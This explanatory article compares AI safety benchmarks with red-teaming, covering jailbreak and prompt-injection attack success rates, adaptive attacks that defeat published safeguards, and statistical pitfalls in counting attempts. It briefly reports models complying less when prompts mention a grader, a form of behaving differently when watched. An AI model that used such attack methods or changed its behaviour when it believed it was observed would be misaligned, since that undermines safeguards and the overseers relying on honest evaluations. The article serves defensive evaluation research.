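# Why red-teaming results are harder to compare across AI models than benchmark scores

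## Benchmarks and red-teaming: two ways to test a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce harmful text, such as instructions for a crime or encouragement to someone thinking of self-harm. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which include training a model to refuse some requests, filtering what users send and what the model returns, and monitoring for misuse. Testers have two main ways to check how well these safeguards work. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which testers apply in the same way to every model. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave and adapt their attempts to its responses. They are often looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

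Benchmarks and red-teaming can both produce a percentage, and the two percentages look similar. Suppose a company is choosing between two models, A and B, for a chatbot on its website. It sends both models the same 200 prompts (a prompt is the text a user types to a model) and counts the harmful answers. Then it gives each model to a separate red team for a week. The numbers in this example are invented, but testers use these procedures.

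### A benchmark, from prompts to grade

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a large safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Its official test set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, ranging from violent crime to defamation and specialized advice on health or law. The prompt writers imagined both users who ask for harmful material outright and users who know a little about how models refuse. Each item consists of one prompt and one response. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot tune a model to them, and offers a practice set from the same pool.

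Before the run, testers fix the model's settings, such as its temperature (how much chance enters into its choice of words). How closely these must match across models depends on the test's purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives advice on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators always to score every model by the same criteria and with the same graders. It is less strict about prompts and settings, because an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need to prompt each model differently.

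A program then sends the prompts, collects the responses and passes them to a judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure or, in red-teaming, as a successful attack. AILuminate's judge is a panel of language models, and people check a small share of its verdicts. Its builders tuned the panel to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so it also flags many harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this has a limited effect on the grades because the same panel judges the models that set the standard. Their argument holds as long as the panel errs about equally on all models.

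The score is the percentage of responses that break the rules. To grade a model, MLCommons divides its score by that of a reference model, the worse of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" requires a score of no more than 0.1%, regardless of the reference model's score.

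Suppose Model A gives 6 harmful answers to the company's 200 prompts, or 3%, and Model B gives 14, or 7%. If the reference scores 4%, the ratios are 0.75 and 1.75, so Model A is "Good" and Model B is "Fair". Both scores come from the same questions and the same judge, but the company should be cautious about the difference, since two equally safe models would show a gap this wide by chance roughly one time in fifteen. More prompts would resolve that uncertainty, but more prompts of the same sort would not show what a determined attacker could do. Ghosh and colleagues write that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get a "substantially higher unsafe rate" than their benchmark records.

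### A week with a red team

A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) illustrates the difference between the two methods. In one task, a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. In what NIST calls model testing, the chatbot received prewritten prompts, such as "Who are Monica's love interests?", about the series *Friends*. Red-teamers were asked to get the chatbot to reveal a spoiler or withhold information that wasn't one, and they chose how to do it. Afterwards, they reported in a questionnaire how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and whether they had needed to change strategy.

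In *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, divides a full red-teaming exercise into four steps. Testers set up the team and its objectives; develop attack prompts and enter them into the model; analyse which attacks led to harmful output; and act on the findings, perhaps publishing them. Ofcom based this account on interviews, a literature review and exercises in which its own staff took part. It notes that testers tailor each exercise to its target, so the prompts differ "from model to model and from exercise to exercise".

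Red-teaming starts with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what goals, access and resources they have, and what counts as success. These choices shape much of the test that follows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares them to deciding how to test a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its testers lockpicks and rope. A bank worried about someone talking their way in gives them personnel files instead, since lockpicks would make the staff suspicious. The company in our example gives Model A to two doctors and a security tester, who are asked to look for dangerous health advice. It gives Model B to four security testers, who may look for anything.

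The two exercises become less alike in the second step. Model A's team spends Monday testing a range of medical topics, notices that the answers get worse as a conversation gets longer, and spends the rest of the week on long conversations. Model B's team doesn't see that pattern, but it finds lapses in one foreign language and investigates those instead. Neither team tests its own model for the problem the other team found.

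Teams then usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the judge considers achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts. Ofcom instead uses the share of all prompts that succeed, which would give different figures for the same week. Model A's team reaches 9 of its 20 goals, a rate of 45%, and Model B's team reaches 12 of its 40, a rate of 30%.

The company hardly needs the rates for the fourth step, though. It has transcripts of the failures and a description of each model's weaknesses, so it can add a filter, ask the developer for more training or drop the product. Experts told Ofcom that firms find this step difficult and sometimes skip it because they are eager to release.

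### Who attacks, and what they attack

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six public cases and found three types of red team: hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at an event, and language models that attack a model automatically. OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and according to Ofcom, each spent 10 to 40 hours on it. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, who wrote nearly 40,000 attacks over eight months. Crowds usually have a time limit, and Feffer and colleagues report that crowds tended to stick to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. Experts had more freedom and probed more deeply. Automated teams are limited by their supply of starting prompts and their computing power.

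An automated test that replays a fixed list of attacks is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming, however hostile the prompts, because it sends the same prompts whatever the model answers. CSET surveyed 23 tools for red-teamers and evaluators and found that most of those that test a model directly run a prepared series of prompts through a prepared sequence of steps. Some tools can adapt during a test. Microsoft's PyRIT, for example, can set one AI system to attack another and react to its answers. MLCommons has drafted a benchmark made of attacks, the AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark, which keeps the hazard categories and judging method of the original AILuminate benchmark and measures how far a model's safety falls when the prompts are adversarial. Safety fell for every model tested, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), including several that had earned "Good" or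 "Very Good" under ordinary prompts.

Red-teaming attacks can also be turned into a benchmark. Anthropic published the 38,961 red-teaming attacks from its crowdworkers so that others could use them on other models. Anyone who sends those prompts unchanged to a new model and scores the answers by one rule is running a benchmark.

Whether testers get a model alone or one with safeguards around it matters just as much. The results pages for AILuminate, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, list "bare models", which have no outside filter or moderation, separately from "AI systems", which may combine a model with several such layers. A bare model may still refuse a request, because refusal training changes the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* makes a related distinction based on the purpose of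 the test. Developers test before safeguards are in place to learn the worst a model could do, and again afterwards to learn how much of that the safeguards stop. If the company had given one team a bare model and the other a finished product, its two success rates would have measured different kinds of things.

### Microsoft's lesson

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from that work, the third of which is "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". One of the two reasons it gives is that a benchmark measures harms its writers had already thought of, whereas new abilities can bring harms that nobody has yet defined. When language models became more persuasive, for example, the team examined whether one of them, connected to speech software,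 could run a voice scam from start to finish.

The other reason is that risk depends on how a model is used. The same model may help one customer with creative writing and summarize patient records for another, and the second use is far riskier. They argue that no single set of benchmarks can fully assess a system's safety across such uses, so a red team has to start by considering where people will use the system.

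Bullwinkel and colleagues write that benchmarks make it easy to compare several models on a common dataset, while red-teaming takes much more human effort but can produce findings for the next benchmark. They do not rank one method above the other. Microsoft divides the work accordingly, and teams other than the red team run the standard safety datasets. This is a team's account of its own practice, and it includes no side-by-side trial of the two methods. Still, the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for AI developers, distinguishes them in nearly the same way. Ofcom, a regulator, says more bluntly that red-team results are hard to compare, even between two exercises in the same organization.

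### From war games to percentages

Red-teaming was not developed to compare systems. Feffer and colleagues trace the idea back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious institutions, and the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" played the Soviet Union against a "blue team" that played the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the practice to think through a system's weak points from an adversary's perspective. Writers in that field warned against treating it as an audit, because people who feel inspected share less about what might be wrong.

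Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the work expanded to cover harmful text and images, and soon there was too much to do by hand. A US executive order of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found that definition strikingly vague. It didn't specify who should attack, with what resources, or how to report the results, and organizations have made different choices on each.

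Red-teaming results have also changed form. They were traditionally qualitative, describing which weaknesses a system had and which attacks worked, according to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Increasingly, they are attack success rates, which people use to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another or that a new safeguard has helped. CSET likewise counts such summary figures among the main features of most red-teaming reports today. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rates often cannot support these claims.

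Official guidance has so far dealt with benchmarks, whose scores are easier to compare across models than red-teaming results. NIST opened draft guidelines on automated benchmarks for comment in January 2026, with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test later. The International Network's guide of the same year names comparability as a principle of good test design but does not cover red-teaming.

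Two test results are comparable if a difference between them reflects a difference between the models. The company's benchmark scores, 3% for Model A and 7% for Model B, are reasonably comparable because the prompts and the judge stayed the same. They suggest that Model A is safer. The red teams' figures, 45% for Model A and 30% for Model B, suggest the opposite, but the testers, their instructions, their goals and how their week unfolded all changed along with the model. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the models, or what testers would have to hold fixed to find out.

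## What adapting to the model finds that a fixed test misses

The simplest way to make the two red teams' results comparable would be to give both the same prompts and allow no changes. That would turn the exercise into a benchmark, and the company would never learn that Model A gets worse in long conversations or that Model B has lapses in one foreign language.

People who favour red-teaming usually say it is more in-depth than a benchmark and more responsive to differences between models. Depth means making many attempts at one weakness, with each attempt building on the model's reply to the last. Responsiveness means that testers end up running different tests on models that fail in different places. Both advantages depend on testers seeing the model's replies and being free to act on them.

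### What testers do with a model's replies

The most basic way to adapt to a model is to follow up on its replies. If the model refuses most of a request but answers part of it, a red-teamer tries again from the part it answered, whereas in a benchmark the reply is scored as a pass or a fail and the test continues to the next item.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that automates this process. One model writes a test prompt, the model under test answers it, and a third model judges the answer. The system stores each verdict and uses it to choose the next test. It covers every category of risk first, then returns more often to the categories with the highest average risk score so far, varying the prompts to avoid repetition. Every model with results for both methods had a higher failure rate under the adaptive version than when the same starting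 prompts were replayed unchanged. Part of that increase follows from the design, since a system that keeps returning to weak spots will record more failures per attempt. But the system also turned some prompts that a model had handled safely into ones it handled unsafely.

Some weaknesses appear only after several exchanges, so a test made of single prompts cannot reveal them. A model's reply depends on everything in the conversation so far, which lets a tester work towards a goal gradually.

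Testers can also look for weaknesses peculiar to one model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a large model may be able to read and follow instructions written in a code, while a small one can't read them, so testing the small model for this would waste time. In one operation, Microsoft's team tried a range of techniques on a model that accepts both text and images, and found the image input much easier to exploit, which a set of text prompts would have missed.

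Finally, red-teamers can look for harms that nobody has listed, such as the automated voice scam that Microsoft's team examined. The experiments below can't measure this advantage, because nearly all of them start from a fixed list of harmful goals and let the attacker vary only the method.

### The same systems under fixed and adaptive attack

In the best-known experiment, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 published safeguards. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email. Most of the safeguards' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing them against a fixed set of known attacks or a weak automated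 attack.

Nasr and colleagues followed each developer's test procedure but replaced the attacks. In their automated attacks, a program proposed prompts, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. For each safeguard, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they did not tightly limit computing power. They also held an online competition with more than 500 people.

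The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 safeguards. For MetaSecAlign, it rose from 2% with a public benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive attacks in the same setting. For two others, it rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. PIGuard, a filter, held up somewhat better but still failed 71% of the time. Knowing how a particular safeguard works can raise the success rate. Against the MELON safeguard, a search program succeeded 76% of the time without any information about its design and 95% of the time with the published description.

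Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across safeguards, because the test procedures differed. Their attackers also had more computing power and more freedom to adapt than those in the original tests, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. It still shows that a near-zero score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard will withstand other attacks.

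*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later tested three of the same safeguards, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Fixed attacks had low success rates against all three, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40 of the more vulnerable cases. Nasr and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, but at much higher rates.

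The main evidence on long conversations comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), for which Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four safeguards, each on the same small Llama 3 model. The goals were 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and a red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each. If the result was only a partial success, a second person started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A language model then made a final check.

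Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the three safeguards whose models they could download, and counted a goal as achieved if any of the six succeeded. Human attackers' success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. Of the successful human attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn of conversation.

The human red-teamers could hold a conversation with the model, while the automated attacks had to succeed in a single message. Some of the automated attacks also adjust to a model's replies, so this was not a pure comparison of fixed with adaptive testing. Some of the attacks counted in the 91.62% may not have needed several turns, since nobody asked the red-teamers to try to succeed in one. Li and colleagues suggest asking them to do this in a follow-up study.

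These experiments used models that are now old. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three newer ones from Anthropic: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco used the same 7,826 harmful goals for all three and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The table gives the success rates for three kinds of attack.

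| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | no test |
| One rewording, without seeing any reply | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that uses the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The top row makes the contrast look slightly larger than it is, because Franco counted each of the six templates tried on a goal as a separate attempt but counted a whole search as one. But even if the 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 had all been on different goals, they would have covered only about 1% of the goals.

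The middle row complicates the case for adapting. Against Fable 5.1, a single rewording by a program that never saw a reply did nearly as well as the full search. By the search program's own scoring, more than half of its successes against the two Fable models also came at the first step, when it had no replies to learn from. So some of what a fixed list misses may be due to stale prompts rather than a lack of feedback. (Franco tested Fable 5.1 months after the others and with a different attacking model, so its column is harder to compare with theirs.)

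The three models also failed on different subjects. With the rewording and search attacks combined, Opus 4.8 failed 26.7% of the time on phishing and ransomware, where both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 failed 45.6% of the time on psychological manipulation. Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A red team with a week to test each model would probably have focused on different subjects for each one.

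Adaptive tests can also show that a model has become harder to attack. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 red-teamers refined their attacks on versions of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. They succeeded 36.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 11.7% against a version with extra training on which instructions to obey. When a monitor also checked that version's output, the rate fell to 7.1%.

### Why identical prompts can be an unequal test

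A benchmark can favor one model even when every model gets the same prompts, depending on where the prompts came from. Suppose Model A's red team saved 200 prompts that had worked on it, and the company sent them to both Model A and Model B. Model A would fail nearly all of them, because they were chosen for making it fail. Model B would fail only those that also happened to work on it, so it would look much safer. A list from Model B's team could produce the opposite ranking.

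Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this problem in ordinary language tasks, before chatbots were common. They took four sets of questions and, using one model at a time, removed the questions that were easy for that model. They then tested 18 models on the remaining questions, which were harder for nearly all of them. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. However, the ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and the questions were especially hard for models built on the same base as the filter. Some of the changes in ranking may have been noise, since scores this close can change places by chance.

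Attacks on chatbots carry over from one model to another, but unevenly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern from an earlier competition, and also that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. A list of attacks developed on a weak model may therefore make all strong models look equally safe, and one developed on a particular company's model may be unusually hard on that company's next model.

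Training can make a fixed test overstate a model's resistance to attacks. If a list of attacks is public, a developer can train a model to refuse those prompts, and the score will improve whether or not the model resists new ones. MLCommons keeps the official prompts of its jailbreak test secret, but developers can still learn what such prompts look like from the practice set. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), some may train a system to recognize the features of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when the request is harmless.

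### Leaked, saturated and recognizable tests

Outsiders can rarely prove that a model has trained on test items, but they can compare its scores on old and new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this for ten guardrail models, filters that label a prompt safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly labeled 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The gap for one version of IBM's Granite Guardian was 6.5 points. Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into some filters' training data. That is plausible, but the new prompts may simply have been harder, since many of them framed harmful requests as professional work.

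A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models when nearly all of them pass nearly every item. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that the most informative prompts for any model are those it passes about half the time, and that these differ from model to model. They don't think red-teaming solves the problem, because the attacks it finds are often specific to one model and hard to place on a common scale.

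In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found average scores of 97.5% and at least 99% on two existing sets of safety tests. They then generated new harmful prompts, based partly on records of real incidents involving AI, and gave every model the same ones. The gap between the best and worst model grew from 14.1 points to 47.7. Five well-known models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3, scored at least 93% on the old tests but below 70% on the new prompts. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%.

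The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.016, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Deniz and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to the old score's mix of two different measurements, rather than to the age of the prompts. The score averaged seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two that check its output for harmful language. When they used only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.670. A benchmark's designers can correct this mixing without any red-teaming.

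Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 models with openly available weights to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. They also sent HarmBench's requests to 35 models with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, but only 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer.

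Compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Since either message made the models more cautious, the first drop isn't good evidence that they behave better because they have recognized a test. If recognition does matter, it is also a problem for red-teaming, since a model might recognize a red-teamer's prompts just as easily.

### A fair comparison for the wrong attacker

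These findings support an objection to choosing models by benchmark. Even if the scores are comparable, meaning that a difference between them comes from the models, they may rank the models in the wrong order for someone worried about a determined attacker. Such an attacker keeps looking until something works, and a model's average over a list of prompts doesn't measure how well it withstands that.

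*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models with the same software and the same judge. The average success rate was about three times as high against GPT-5.1 (29.5%) as against GPT-OSS-120B (9.13%). But the most effective attack on each model worked 94% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 82% against GPT-OSS-120B, so someone who could try all 30 would find much less difference between the two.

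Li and colleagues found that their red-teamers broke a safeguard called CYGNET more often than another called RR, even though CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better. This reversal is only suggestive, because the automated results for CYGNET came from its developers' own paper rather than from the same test, but it is the kind of error we would expect if the objection is right.

The objection matters less when the concern is ordinary use. Most customers of the company's chatbot will never attack it, and the company may mainly want to know how often it gives them harmful answers. Red-teaming is badly suited to measuring that. Zhang and colleagues stress that their failure rates don't estimate how often failures happen in real use, and they still consider fixed prompts valuable for tracking known risks. Fixed attacks are also a reasonable test of what happens when someone copies an old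 jailbreak from the internet, and the recent Anthropic models did very well on that test.

MLCommons has a name for the drop in a model's safety under attack, the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = acceptable responses to ordinary prompts (%) − acceptable responses under attack (%)

A model that goes from 97% to 80% has a gap of 17 points. One that goes from 75% to 70% has a gap of only 5, but it is worse in both conditions, so a buyer needs the two scores as well as the gap. (These figures are invented.)

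Red-teaming can't certify a model as safe either because, as CSET (2025) points out, it can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. A team that finds little may have tested a robust model or looked in the wrong places. The benchmark scores of 3% and 7% may better predict what customers will see on the company's website, if the prompts resemble what customers type. The red team's 45% for Model A doesn't estimate that, because the team spent most of its week on long conversations, where it already knew the model did badly.

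## When two attack success rates measure the same thing

The company's red teams achieved 45% of their goals against Model A and 30% against Model B. To conclude that Model B is safer, the company would have to assume that the two percentages measure the same quantity. The argument against assuming this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To compare two models, testers have to measure the same quantity on each.
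2. A red-teaming result depends on the attackers, their goals, their access, their budget and the scoring, as well as on the model.
3. In-depth red-teaming lets those other things vary with the model.
4. So a difference between two red-teaming results need not be a difference between the models.

The first premise is close to a definition of comparability. Plenty of evidence supports the second, including the jump in success rates when Nasr and colleagues tested the same safeguards with adaptive attacks instead of fixed ones.

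The third premise is the one people can reasonably contest. Red-teamers have to be free to adapt their prompts, but the rest of the test doesn't have to change too. The company could give both models to the same testers, with the same goals, hours and judge, and leave only the prompts up to them. The prompts would then differ because the models responded differently, which is the point of the test, and the company could still learn something about the two models by comparing the results.

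Other parts of the test tend to change along with the prompts. A team that has found a promising weakness will want more time for it, a specialist, or new goals that exploit it. The company's two teams had different members and goals before they sent any prompts. So the third premise describes a common but avoidable practice. The conclusion is also modest, because differences between the models could still explain the whole gap between 45% and 30%.

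### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem by analogy with a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. These figures are indisputable as a description of the patients in the trial. Someone who says that the new treatment is better is also inferring something about patients outside the trial, and judging that three-year survival is a good measure of "better", whatever the side effects or the cost.

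Statisticians call the observed figure an estimate and the underlying quantity an estimand. Here the estimand is the three-year survival rate among all the patients the treatment is meant for. If the researchers had compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on the other, nobody would accept the result. Enrolling more patients would reduce the role of chance, but the trial would still be comparing two different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that studies of attacks on AI models often make this kind of mistake without anyone noticing.

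To say what an attack success rate estimates, they use what they call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- **A success criterion**, which settles exactly which responses count as harmful. This is the ideal rule, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a company's policy, and the judge in a test only approximates it.
- **A goal distribution**, the whole population of harmful requests that the testers care about. The goals in the test are a sample from it.
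- **Conditions**, which cover the attackers' resources, information and constraints.

Testers also need a rule for combining several attempts at a goal into one verdict. Once they make these choices, the estimand is the probability that an attack on a goal drawn from the distribution succeeds.

Model A's 45% is an estimate of how many of the goals involving dangerous health advice two doctors and a security tester would achieve in a week. Model B's 30% is an estimate of how many harmful goals of any kind four security testers would achieve in a week. Even if the company knew both percentages exactly, it wouldn't know which model is safer.

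Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that a difference between the two estimands would support the claim someone wants to make. The company's results fail this requirement. Measurement validity requires that each rate be a sound estimate of its own estimand. It won't be if the judge makes more errors on one model's responses or the prompts are a poor sample of the goals. A precise definition isn't enough to meet either requirement. Testers could define a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but they would learn nothing about safety.

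Using the same procedure on both models doesn't guarantee that these requirements hold. Anthropic published results for several companies' models on one set of 1,130 attacks in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on its tests of the model. It described the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as "not directly comparable" because that model had been a target in the competition that produced the attacks.

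Testers also don't always need to use the same procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine measuring toxic speech from a system used in both English and French. The testers would need one definition of toxic speech but different prompts for each language. This supports the case against the third premise, because it means red-teamers can send different prompts to two models and still measure the same thing.

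The framework applies only when people want to compare success rates, not when a red team is simply looking for examples of failure.

### A case study: 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods on Llama 2, a model from Meta. Huang and colleagues' own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how a model chooses its words. GCG, an established method, searches for an effective prompt. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

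But the two methods didn't have the same number of chances. For each goal, Generation Exploitation collected 8 responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge to evaluate. GCG ran 500 search steps for each goal and then produced a single response for the judge.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

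1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works one time in a hundred has a probability of 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, of working at least once in 392 attempts. It would almost certainly count as a success under the rule for Generation Exploitation and as a failure under the rule for GCG.

This doesn't show that GCG is the better method, or even as good. Its one response came at the end of a long search, so the attack took a lot of computation. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, in which the judge would also see responses to 392 of the 500 prompts GCG tried during the search.

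They then tested how much repetition could achieve by itself. They sent 100 harmful prompts to two sizes of Llama 2 and collected 49 responses to each prompt at each temperature setting. Higher temperatures make responses more random. On the larger model, about 20% of single attempts succeeded at nearly every temperature, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature.

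The two measures diverged because higher temperatures spread the risk across more prompts. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, so the average hardly moved. Over many attempts, though, a small chance counts for a great deal. A prompt that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 49 attempts. Someone who asked whether a higher temperature makes this model easier to attack would get a different answer depending on how they counted. (On the smaller model, the success rate for single responses rose more clearly as well.)

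Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues. That study gave each method about 50 tries at each goal but gave the baseline, the harmful prompts with no jailbreak, only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries too, on the smaller Llama 2 model at a high temperature, it succeeded on 83% of the goals. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on the same model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the exact gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage could have come from the extra tries.

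Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. They sent 50 harmful requests, again without a jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 model. None of their three judges recorded a success when the model gave one response to each request. When it gave 100, the judge with the lowest count found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

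Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models fail far less often on any one attempt, but the case study's statistical point applies to any model that sometimes fails. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that an automated attacker using prompt injections against the model in coding tasks succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% of the time with 200.

### Different ways of counting the same attempts

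Two studies can allow the same number of attempts and still calculate success rates differently. Suppose a tester has ten goals and two prompt templates, and tries each template once on each goal. One template works on goals 1 to 4, and the other on goals 4 to 6. The tester could report any of three success rates.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 7 of 20 | 35% |
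| Goals achieved by the better template | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Goals achieved by at least one template | 6 of 10 | 60% |

People call all three of these attack success rates, and even the more specific names are unreliable. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues used "Top-1" for the kind of figure in the bottom row, while Yu and colleagues, who developed another jailbreak method, used it for the kind in the middle row.

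The right figure depends on the threat model. Someone who copies a single jailbreak from the internet can achieve at most 40% of these goals, while someone who tries everything available can achieve 60%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that a developer should look at the full range of an attack's versions. In the two attack families they discuss, the best single version failed on some prompts where other versions succeeded. A developer who looked only at the better template in our example would block goals 1 to 4 but leave 5 and 6 achievable.

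The rate will also probably be higher if the tester scores the templates on the same goals the attacker used to develop them, rather than on new goals, because the templates may be tuned to those goals.

In the coding and computer-use tests in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In the coding results below, a filter checked incoming material for prompt injections, and both models used "thinking", meaning they reasoned at length before acting. The computer-use results are for one model without the filter.

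| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 with thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 without thinking | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |

In both tests, which model ranks as more robust depends on whether you count successful attempts or the scenarios in which they occurred. About twice as many attempts succeeded against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but in fewer scenarios. The models differ by only one or two scenarios, so these results are weak evidence about which is safer. Still, a developer could truthfully report either model as the more robust by choosing which column to publish.

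### How the number of attempts can reverse a ranking

The number of attempts can change which model looks safer, even when both models face the same number. Suppose the company somehow knew each model's true chance of failing on every goal. (These figures are invented and are separate from the red teams' results.) Model A fails half the time on 10% of the goals and never on the rest. Model B fails 3% of the time on every goal. If testers make K independent attempts at each goal, the expected success rates are:

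Model A: 0.10 × (1 − 0.5^K)

Model B: 1 − 0.97^K

| Attempts at each goal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 78.2% |

Model A looks worse after one attempt, and the two models are about equal after three. After fifty, attacks have succeeded on nearly eight times as many goals against Model B as against Model A. Model A has a few serious weaknesses, and once an attacker has found them, further attempts achieve nothing. Model B is slightly weak everywhere, so a persistent attacker will eventually succeed on most goals.

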